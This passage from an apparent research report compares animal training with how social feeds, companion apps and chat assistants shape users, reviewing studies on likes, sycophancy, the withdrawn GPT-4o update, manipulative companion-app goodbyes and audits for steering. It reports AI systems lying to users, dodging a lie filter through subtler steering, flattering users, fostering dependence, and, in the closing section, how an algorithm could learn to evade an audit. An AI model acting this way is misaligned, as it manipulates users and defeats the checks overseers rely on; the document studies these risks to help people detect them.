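A very capable system might not need slow training, because it could persuade people with arguments or deceive them. The booking chatbot deceived its users. It could satisfy them with one false sentence, so it never had to change them.

This is a good reason not to treat shaping as the main danger. But a system that seeks reward isn't limited to one method, and the same chatbot switched to subtler steering when a filter blocked its lies. Shaping requires no false statements, so a check for false statements alone could miss it. The methods can also work together. The trial by Shen and colleagues included assistants with the hidden goal of increasing users' dependence and engagement, and a dependent user would give an assistant more opportunities to persuade.

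### Pets that influence their owners

An AI may need less intelligence to shape human behavior than the comparison with animal training suggests. *The canine model of AGI* (2023), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, points out that dogs get people to buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery. Dogs came to do this without planning it, because people fed and bred the friendly ones, and the dogs that survived were good at making people fond of them. Cowen expects the same of chatbots, since people will recommend the ones they like and companies will produce more of them. The result would be a partnership in which people spend a little too much on machines that please them.

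Cats provide an example closer to training. In 2009 the animal behavior researcher Karen McComb and colleagues reported that some cats, when they want food, add a high, crying sound to their purr. People hear these purrs as more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, even if they have never owned a cat. McComb suspected that cats learn to exaggerate the sound once it works. If so, owners reinforce the purr by feeding the cat, and are themselves rewarded when the unpleasant sound stops.

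These cases show that an animal can influence a more intelligent one by controlling something it wants, such as affection or relief from a noise. A chatbot could therefore influence people without being smarter than they are. But pets control only small things. Their owners control the food and decide whether they may breed, so in that sense power does depend on who controls the rewards.

Cowen's comparison is less reassuring about what selection produces, because dogs became friendly over many generations while people could see how they behaved. The booking chatbot became more pleasing within a few rounds of training by lying about something its users could not see.

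## Observations of feeds, companion apps and chat assistants

A simulated user changes in whatever way its designer has allowed for. To learn whether real products train people, researchers have to study feeds, companion apps and chat assistants in use, often without access to the company's own records. Their findings can support four separate claims about a product:

- A feature exists.
- The feature changes what users do.
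- A person or an optimization process selected the feature because of that change.
- The change harms the user.

Evidence that a feature changes behavior doesn't show why the company kept it or whether it harms users. For example, a language app may display how many days in a row someone has practiced Spanish, and this may bring the learner back each evening. The company may have kept the display for another reason, and the learner may be glad to have come back. For the comparison with animal training, selection (why the company kept the feature) matters most, because an influence counts as training only if it moves behavior toward a target.

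### Likes and the timing of posts

People often call social media a Skinner box, after the cage in which a rat presses a lever for food. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested the comparison on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums on men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The study treated each post as a press of the lever and its likes as the food.

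Animals that earn food at a higher rate pause for less time between presses. One explanation is that waiting has a cost, since it delays the next reward, and the cost is higher when rewards are plentiful. Acting quickly also has a cost, in effort. In a simple version of this trade-off, leaving a gap of τ between posts costs C/τ in effort and R̄τ in missed rewards, where C is how much the person minds the effort and R̄ is their average reward per unit of time. The total cost is lowest when

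τ = √(C / R̄)

so a person whose likes start arriving four times as fast should wait half as long before posting again.

The researchers' model adjusts its estimate of R̄ after every post. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady pace. When a user's estimated rate of reward was high, the next post came about 18% (roughly eight hours) sooner. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. On all four sites, Herrnstein's equation for a single activity described the relation between likes and posting better than a straight line did.

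Records like these can't show that likes caused people to post. Someone on vacation may take better pictures, get more likes for them and also have more to post. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received likes that supposedly came from other participants, 0 to 9 in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

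Together, the records and the experiment are good evidence that likes affect how often people post, though not by much. They do not support the popular idea that people get hooked because likes are unpredictable. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) lists variable reward schedules among the ways digital platforms strengthen addictive behavior. But the meme experiment changed only the average number of likes, which were equally unpredictable in both halves of the session.

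#### Reward or habit

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of posting, using records from 2,696 people on Twitter, now X. The best models combined reward learning with habit, which here means continuing to post at one's recent average pace regardless of how many likes the posts get. These models also fitted the data better than Lindström's.

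A model can fit data well and still describe the wrong process, so Turner and colleagues looked for a pattern that only reward learning would produce. A reward learner should post again sooner after a post that gets more likes than their recent ones. Every model that included reward learning produced this pattern in simulated data, and none of the others did. The pattern also appeared in the real data.

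People who posted more often relied more on habit, though the relationship was weak. This doesn't fit the idea that heavy users are chasing likes. However, the model doesn't distinguish habit from a fixed schedule, since someone who posts every weekday for work will also repeat their recent pace. Older users and men relied slightly more on habit, and younger users and women slightly more on reward.

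Neither study examined whether a platform had selected these changes. Likes come from other users, who have no common target behavior and don't gradually require more before giving one. But a platform decides who sees each post, so it could in principle ration likes to steer what people do. Lindström and colleagues note that their data cannot show whether heavy use is addictive, and Turner and colleagues found no relation between well-being and a user's reliance on rewards or habit.

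Likes may also affect what people say. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which people whose expressions of moral outrage got positive feedback were more likely to express outrage later. Users also adapted to the norms of their own networks. This resembles Verplanck's attempt to get people to state more opinions by agreeing with them, except that here the audience agreed without being told to by an experimenter. The research did not measure what people felt.

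### Notifications and streaks

A notification resembles a cue because it arrives at a definite moment. It meets Pryor's stricter conditions for cue control only if the user opens the app whenever the phone buzzes and leaves it alone the rest of the time. If the user also checks a silent phone, something else, such as boredom or habit, partly controls the behavior.

In a field experiment published in 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues delivered people's phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. People who got none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. The usual stream of notifications therefore seems to do some harm, but removing this cue did not stop people from wanting to know what they might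 be missing.

A streak counter can make keeping the streak a goal in itself. In studies published in 2023, the marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed them an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even when their past behavior was the same.

A streak usually has a fixed requirement of one lesson or one message a day, so it isn't shaping, though the rising count can make it look that way. As the streak grows, the user loses more by missing a day. If the app also required longer lessons as the learner improved, it would be shaping the learner, probably with the learner's approval.

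### Agreement from chat assistants

Approval reinforces human behavior, and a chat assistant can supply it without limit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what their users had done, counting only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. On requests for personal advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

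The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was to blame. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. This selection makes the models look somewhat worse than an even-handed sample would, because a model could disagree with the readers only by siding with the writer. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of actions that could harm the user or someone else, including deception and irresponsibility, and this result does not depend on Reddit votes.

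#### Effects on judgment

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of this agreement in two randomized experiments. In one, 804 people read about a made-up conflict and a reply from an AI model that either endorsed the main character's behavior or shared the readers' criticism. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant.

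| Difference with the sycophantic AI, on a 7-point scale | Made-up conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may be one reason it affected participants' willingness to make amends.

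Random assignment makes this strong evidence that an assistant's agreement can change a person's judgment. But in the first experiment the comparison reply sided with the critics, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery. The effects on behavior are less certain than those on judgment, because the researchers asked people what they intended to do and didn't check whether anyone apologized or came back.

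If an assistant endorses whatever users have done, it doesn't favor one act over another, but it can still reinforce the habit of asking the assistant, which all these users share. An experiment that tracked real visits over several weeks could test whether it does.

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

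In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

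Here OpenAI describes optimizing for users' approval as a likely cause of sycophancy in one of its own products. Outsiders can seldom establish such a cause. This was OpenAI's best explanation, and it did not come from an experiment that trained the same model with and without the ratings. Nothing in the account indicates that anyone intended the model to flatter users.

In this case the users were more like the trainers. They reinforced flattery by approving of it, much as owners who feed a crying cat may teach it to cry. The update is therefore better evidence of how people can accidentally shape an AI system than of how the system shapes them.

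### Goodbyes in companion apps

Many users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which signals that the app is about to lose their attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23% of conversations in three sets of records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether each app's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

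| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

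#### What keeps people talking

The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. Each person sent a farewell, received a randomly chosen type of reply and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of replies from a fictional company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

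| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

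All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, applies to the number of messages. The most effective tactic added about 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained part of the increase in messages for all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One participant reassured the pleading companion, "You have been more than enough."

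"One more thing" may work partly through ordinary politeness, because the sentence is unfinished and most people would ask what the thing is. That wouldn't make it harmless, since an app can use politeness as easily as curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the phrase worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to require a close bond.

The tactic that kept people longest was also one of the two that did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. A company that measured only time in the app and cancellations would therefore have reason to keep using it. Users' complaints would be a reason to avoid pleading and grabbing.

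#### Did anyone choose these replies?

De Freitas and colleagues infer a motive for the manipulative replies from the apps' business models. The five apps that gave such replies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so longer visits can bring in more revenue. Flourish, which gave none, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

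The comparison fits their explanation, but one exception among six apps is weak evidence. On Character.ai, for instance, users create the characters, so a clingy reply could come from how a user wrote the character. It could also come from a language model imitating the many scenes in fiction where someone begs a lover to stay. To find out, a researcher would need the company's instructions to the model, or the results the company used to choose between versions.

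The experiments also tested a single goodbye. An app that promises "one more thing" withholds something the user wants until they stay, as a trainer does with food. Whether users learn from this depends on what happens over many goodbyes. They might begin to stay longer, or they might learn to close the app without a word to avoid the reproach, which would be a simple form of counter-control.

### What conversation records show

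Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team could study conversations that outsiders never see. To protect privacy, they had other Claude models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

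The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users when to send them, and the users asked for the next message as soon as they got a reply.

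These figures are estimates of risk based on a model's judgments. On a test set, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale had only four levels, so ratings that close could still mix up moderate and severe cases.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, a user had acted on Claude's words in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice won't return to the same conversation to mention it.

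#### Users liked the riskier conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave well below average ratings to those in which they had acted against their values, presumably because they had noticed.

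Training on such ratings could encourage the behavior, as it may have done with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score an assistant's replies during training, would also encourage it. This model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, then used the model to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers among those chosen changed little as the number of replies to choose from increased.

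Users tended to rate riskier conversations higher, while Anthropic's own scoring was roughly neutral. The neutral scoring suggests that Anthropic's training did not strongly favor the behavior but also did little to prevent it. The prompts were artificial and the test covered only one preference model, so the result may not hold for other developers.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people who chose to rate conversations may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

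### Following people for longer

Separate conversations can't show how one person changes over months. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer might be kind, plausible and within the rules, yet after many of them the person could find it hard to see the disagreement any other way. Li and colleagues raise this as a possibility to investigate and don't claim it is common.

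Cause and effect are hard to separate in such cases. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Averages can also hide differences between people. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which more social media use went with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others, and little difference for the rest.

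Randomized trials solve the first problem. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied whether people typed or spoke to a chatbot and what kind of conversations they had. Both affected how emotionally dependent people became and how problematic their use was. People who initially trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive tended to become more dependent.

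This is evidence that design affects dependence over weeks, but not that a system learned to cause dependence, since researchers assigned the conditions. Attachment also isn't always bad for people. The same paper cites a survey in which frequent users were more attached to their chatbots, and attachment was associated with both greater well-being and a less clear sense of self. Li and colleagues also cite a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after using an AI companion.

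Long trials are also hard to interpret because the product can change while they run, a problem animal trainers seldom face. A chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so it responds differently in the 500th conversation than in the tenth. The company may also change the model, its price or its rules without telling anyone. A change in the user could be a response to any of these.

### Tools that people choose for themselves

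Techniques that can keep someone in an app can also help them do what they already want to do. Eken and colleagues describe "just-in-time adaptive interventions", programs that use data from phones and sensors to estimate when a person needs support. A program for someone trying to stop gambling might send a message when a relapse seems likely. Good timing can help or harm people, since the manipulative goodbyes also depend on catching them at the right moment.

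Personalized prompts can lose some of their effect. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) used AI to make short exercise videos that showed each participant's face on the body of someone fitter. Participants chose the body type they wanted. In a one-week trial with 28 people, the videos improved performance, but motivational messages in a clone of the participant's own voice did not.

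A four-week trial with 31 people then compared seeing the videos with not seeing them. Those who saw the videos performed better throughout, but after about two weeks they were no longer improving faster than the others. In interviews, participants said they had got used to the videos. Some had also adopted the fitter self as their goal, which might explain why their performance didn't fall back.

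The sample was small, and exercise is easier to measure than most habits. People saw the videos whether or not they had exercised well, so the videos were not rewards. They were closer to a trainer's prompt, which a good trainer gradually reduces until the learner can manage without it. He and colleagues kept showing the videos, so their trial did not test whether people would have kept exercising without them. A tool meant to make its users independent should have to pass a test of whether they keep the habit once it is withdrawn.

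Many people stop using these products. He and colleagues cite a ten-month study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants were still using it after the first week. According to De Freitas and colleagues, companion apps also lose many users in the long run, even though individual visits can be very long. People's freedom to delete an app limits what it can do to them, whereas the hens in the Brelands' exhibits could not leave.

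### Is there a rising requirement?

None of these studies shows shaping in the full sense, with a requirement that rises toward a target.

The closest candidate comes from the Claude conversations. In most groups of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. A user might begin with a suspicion about a colleague, hear from Claude that it was justified, and go on to describe a larger conspiracy. Read from start to finish, such a conversation looks like training a dog to approach a cupboard one step at a time.

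An animal trainer stops clicking for an old step once the animal is ready for the next one. But in the summaries that Sharma and colleagues published, the assistant confirmed both modest and extravagant claims, so the user was escalating and the assistant was agreeing. When people asked for moral verdicts or scripts to follow, most conversations did not escalate.

If an assistant were shaping its users, records of what they said before each approving reply would show it. Over time, the assistant would stop approving of statements it had once approved of, and would approve only of those closer to some target. The same method would work for a feed, with reach or likes in place of approval.

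None of these studies looked for shaping, so the lack of evidence so far is little help in judging whether it happens. Lindström and Turner did not examine what determined the likes, De Freitas examined each goodbye separately, and Sharma could not track users across conversations. The companies could answer the question for their own products from their records.

| Technique | Closest parallel | Strength of evidence | Main gap |
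|---|---|---|---|
| Reward schedule | Likes on posts | Strong for a modest effect on how often people post | Whether unpredictability matters, and whether platforms ration likes |
| Cue control | Notifications and streak counters | Moderate for effects on mood and persistence | How many visits the cue controls |
| Approval as a reinforcer | Sycophantic replies | Strong for judgment and stated intentions | Actual return visits |
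| Holding back a reward | "One more thing" after a goodbye | Strong for about a minute of extra conversation | Effects of many goodbyes, and whether companies chose the tactic |
| Shaping | Conversations in which false beliefs grow | Weak, because the assistant did not seem to require more | Records of what earned approval over time |
| Fading of prompts | Personalized exercise videos | Very weak, because the prompts never faded | What people do after the prompts stop |

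## How people can tell they are being trained

Companies could look for shaping in their own records, but users have much less information. They can observe what they do, which rewards they get, and what happens when they stop, but not the rewards they missed, how the product responds to other users, or the score its algorithm is designed to raise.

### Asking people

The simplest test is to ask people whether something is influencing them, which requires no records or help from the company. Its main weakness, as the laboratory dispute over awareness showed, is that short interviews miss things people know, while long ones can put ideas into their heads.

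People may also miss manipulation if they judge an influence by whether they liked it. Sabour and colleagues collected feedback from participants who had used either a neutral assistant or one that secretly promoted harmful options. In emotional situations, 86.4% found the assistant with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral assistant. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have seen almost no difference, although the manipulative assistant moved people to a harmful option about three times as often. The gap was wider in financial situations, where 86.8% found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

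### Comparing behavior with an earlier baseline

A person can use records such as a phone's screen-time log or old bank statements to compare what they do now with what they did before they began using a product. They should compare against the same starting date each time, because gradual change is hard to see from one month to the next. If their use grows by 5% a month, they will hardly notice the monthly increase, but after two years their use will have more than tripled.

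Even a large change in behavior has many possible causes. A person who opens a news app three times as often in the fall may be following an election. Even if the app caused the change, it may not have trained the person, since people also find more uses for a tool as they get to know it.

### Withdrawing the reward and restoring it

Taking a reward away and then restoring it, as Verplanck's students did in some of their conversations, gives better evidence that the reward is causing the behavior. Users can try this with any reward they can switch off, such as like counts or an assistant's praise.

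Someone who suspects that likes make them post more often can test this by hiding the like counts in three of the next six weeks, chosen at random. If they chose the weeks themselves, they might hide the likes when they were too busy to post anyway. There are 20 ways to choose three weeks out of six, so if likes make no difference, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the hidden weeks will be the three with the fewest posts. With four weeks out of eight, the chance is 1 in 70.

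A week may be too short for this test, because an act that earned only occasional rewards can persist long after the rewards stop. The person also knows which weeks the rewards are off, and may post less because they expect to. Some changes don't reverse when the rewards stop. If an assistant's agreement has convinced someone that a colleague is plotting against them, they won't drop the belief just because the assistant stops agreeing.

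A clear result shows that the reward affects the behavior, but it doesn't show that anyone is trying to produce that behavior. For example, most people would call a friend less often if the friend stopped sounding pleased to hear from them.

### Varying one's own acts

A person can find out what earns a reward by changing one thing they do and seeing whether the response changes. Some ChatGPT users already do this. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. One person building a startup deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, or asked the same question in different ways and found that the answer changed to suit the wording.

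These tests are easy to get wrong. An assistant that praises a bad plan may be flattering the user, or it may have missed the flaw. To tell which, the user could submit the plan in two new conversations, once as their own and once as a stranger's. If the assistant criticizes the plan only when it is presented as a stranger's, it can evidently detect the flaw.

Another user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than mentioning feeling unwell after eating them and asking whether they are an allergen. The neutral question may well get a more balanced answer, but it leaves out the symptom, which the assistant needs to know. A fairer comparison would mention the symptom in both questions and change only the answer the user seems to hope for.

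Chat assistants' replies also vary randomly, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. Suppose an assistant praises 70% of plans that users present as their own and 50% of plans they attribute to strangers. A user would need to submit about 90 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few people would submit that many by hand, but a simple program could.

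#### Testing for a rising requirement

None of these tests is specific to shaping. To check for shaping, a user could save a message that the AI warmly approved of and send it again some months later. If the AI no longer approves of it but does approve of a more extreme version, the requirement for approval may have risen.

The company may have changed the model in the meantime. To test for this, the user could ask a friend with a new account to send the old message on the same day. If the friend gets the approval that the user no longer gets, an update for everyone can't explain the difference. The assistant may have learned something about the user. The user could then check whether its requirements keep moving in one direction.

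### Comparing notes with other people

Some of the Reddit users compared ChatGPT with other assistants, books or search results, and one advised checking at least three independent sources. But three assistants may not be independent if their developers trained them on similar text and ratings.

Users also compared versions of ChatGPT, often from memory. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. OpenAI says the update it withdrew for excessive flattery came out on April 25. The user may have been thinking of an earlier April version, but there is no way to check without saved replies.

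A large group of users who pooled their records could find differences in treatment that none of them could see alone, such as an app praising one person for something it ignores in another. These differences can be innocent, as when a language app praises a beginner for a sentence that would be routine for an advanced student.

A group of volunteers can also include none of the people an AI targets. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues gave harmful encouragement mainly to the 2% of simulated users who would reward it. If a real product did the same, a random group of 100 volunteers would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of including no targeted users.

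### How many users notice, and whether it protects them

Noshin and colleagues give a good catalog of the methods people use, but their study can't show how many people detect sycophancy. Those who never noticed it had no reason to post about it, and nobody checked whether the replies users complained about were sycophantic. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy, but caution that such figures, which come from counting words, are approximate. Their 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "conversation", which would also match posts on other subjects.

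Many of the users recognized sycophancy by its compliments, such as praise for a "beautiful" question. One had learned to skip the compliments. That saves time, but it doesn't protect users if the rest of the response also tells them what they want to hear.

In Sabour's trial, giving the assistant a list of manipulation tactics made more participants suspicious in financial situations, but about as many decisions moved to a harmful option as without the list. The tactics may still have worked better on participants who didn't notice them. Comparing the decisions of suspicious and unsuspicious participants would help test this, though suspicious people may also be more careful to begin with.

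People can also notice pressure without escaping it. In the experiments on companion apps, many people who kept writing after saying goodbye did so to repeat that they were leaving. But Verplanck's participant who objected to talking about family ended the training by falling silent. Some of the Reddit users took similar steps, such as switching assistants or no longer asking AI for personal advice.

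Other users recognized the assistant's constant validation but didn't see that as a reason to resist it. They valued this reward, especially during a crisis or when they had nobody else to talk to. Noshin and colleagues found about as much positive feeling about sycophancy as negative.

Discovering flattery can itself do harm. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user abandoned the project after concluding that the praise was empty. The user was right to discount the praise, but its emptiness wasn't evidence that the project was bad.

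### A husband who trained his trainer

In *How Dolphins Saved My Marriage*, abridged from a 2006 New York Times column, the journalist Amy Sutherland describes using exotic animal trainers' methods on her husband, Scott. She thanked him for putting one dirty shirt in the hamper and kissed him for two. When he stormed around the house looking for his keys, she kept washing the dishes and said nothing. She had learned this from a dolphin trainer, who stands still for a few moments after a dolphin makes a mistake because any response might reinforce it. She reports that Scott's temper soon faded.

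Sutherland writes in the *Excerpt* from her later book on the subject that Scott knew a fair amount about animal training and listened to her talk about terms such as "instinctive drift". Even so, he did not realize at first that she was training him, and found out only because she told him. Batista (2006), in *I Am (Apparently) An Exotic Animal*, quotes the part of the column where she tells him and he is "just amused".

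He then began to use the methods himself. One morning, when Sutherland was complaining again about her new braces, he looked at her blankly and didn't reply. She ran out of things to say and started to walk away before she realized what he was doing. She asked him whether he was using the dolphin trainers' technique on her, and eventually he smiled.

Sutherland recognized within minutes that she was being trained, while Scott had missed it for much longer. Both knew about training, but only she had reason to suspect the other of using it. Even so, she noticed too late, after she had already stopped complaining.

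Scott's counter-control worked because Sutherland wanted his attention as much as he wanted hers. A chatbot doesn't want a user's attention in that way, though ignoring it may still affect it if the company trains it on time spent or messages sent. Sutherland could also ask Scott what he was doing and see the answer in his expression.

The story is one spouse's humorous account, so it shows how people can notice they are being trained but not how often they do. It also shows people learning to notice when they are the trainer. Sutherland said in *Love Lessons from a Killer Whale*, an interview with Ullian (2008), that her husband had fallen into the habit of asking her for the weather forecast. This irritated her until she realized she always answered. A chatbot user could similarly ask which of the assistant's habits their own thumbs-up ratings encourage.

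### An audit based on records of choices

An outside auditor could use statistics to look for changes that a person would miss. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes such an audit for algorithms that control people's rewards. It examines two kinds of task that Dezfouli and colleagues also used: choosing between two options, and pressing a key for some images but not others.

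The method starts by fitting a learner model to records of choices and rewards. The model is a neural network with only four internal units, few enough for a researcher to work out what each part does.

The researcher can then ask what the network would predict if the same event happened over and over. Suppose a person keeps choosing one option and never gets a reward. The network's prediction changes after each unrewarded choice until it settles at a value called a fixed point. Here, that value represents the person's resting preference when an option goes unrewarded.

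George and colleagues express this preference as a number, L. If L is the log odds of choosing the option, as the paper's units suggest, the probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Under ordinary conditions, people slightly avoided an option that gave them nothing (L = −0.24, or a 44% chance of choosing it). Under a steering algorithm, they clearly preferred it (L = +1.11, or 75%). George and colleagues report in a second abstract of the work that the fixed points for rewarded choices did not change significantly (p = 0.396), so the algorithm seems to have changed mainly how people responded to getting nothing.

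In the image task, the fixed point for images people should ignore moved from −2.81 to +1.32. The fixed point for images that required a key press split into several unstable points, so the network's predictions no longer settled in one place.

#### Predicting who is susceptible

The paper also reports that a person's baseline preference predicted how susceptible they were to the steering, with a correlation of −0.60, which leaves 64% of the variation in susceptibility unexplained. The roughly 36% of people who resisted the algorithm had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

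This prediction may be less impressive than it looks. The reported slope is −0.86 logits per logit (a logit is the unit of L), which suggests that susceptibility means the size of the shift in L. Suppose people's final values of L are unrelated to their starting values. Someone who starts one unit lower will then shift one unit more on average, which gives a slope of −1. If the values vary equally before and after, the correlation will be −0.71. The reported figures are not far from these, so they might mostly reflect the algorithm bringing people to similar values of L wherever they begin. Random error in the first measurement would have a similar effect. Measuring a control group twice, with no steering in between, would show how much of the correlation arises without manipulation.

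If the prediction does hold up, a manipulator could use it as easily as an auditor, to choose the most promising targets in advance.

#### What the audit would need

The proposed audit fits the small network to each user's records, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose values drift outside the natural range. George and colleagues call the framework deployable, but in their abstracts they give no false-alarm rate and describe no test outside the laboratory tasks.

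False alarms could be common, because people also keep choosing an option that isn't rewarding them when rewards are rare for ordinary reasons. A person who fishes goes back to the same lake after several days without a catch, without an algorithm teaching them to. The natural range would therefore have to be measured in people who face similar odds.

A real service is also harder to describe than a game with two buttons. On a video app, for example, the auditor would have to decide what counts as a choice and what counts as a reward for it. The company usually owns the records, so a user could not run the audit alone.

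### Why most flagged users might not be steered

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few people are being steered. As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose that an algorithm steers 1% of a service's users, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
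| Steered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not steered | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged users, or about 14%, were steered. If the algorithm steered 20% of users, the same test would flag 1,600 steered users and 400 others, so 80% of the flags would be correct. The chance that a flagged person was steered therefore depends on how common steering is, which is usually unknown.

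Testing the flagged users again would help if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. It would flag about 64 of the 80 steered users and 25 of the 495 others, so 72% of those flagged twice would have been steered. But someone the first test wrongly flagged because they like fishing would probably be flagged again for the same reason.

An auditor may be able to show that a service steers some of its users without knowing which ones. If the service steered nobody, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 of 10,000 users, and chance would typically move that number by about 22 in either direction. A count of 575 is more than three times that far from 500, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. But the auditor must know the false-alarm rate precisely, because a true rate of 5.75% would produce about 575 flags even if the service steered nobody.

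### Could a system learn to avoid the test?

The experiments on steering choices provide no direct evidence of whether the algorithm could have avoided detection, because nobody was trying to detect its influence. In principle, ordinary training could teach an algorithm to avoid detection. Suppose a company lowers an algorithm's score whenever a user's resting preference leaves the natural range. The algorithm will learn to favor reward schedules that keep each user just inside that range. This can happen even if the algorithm has no understanding of audits and its engineers added the penalty to protect users.

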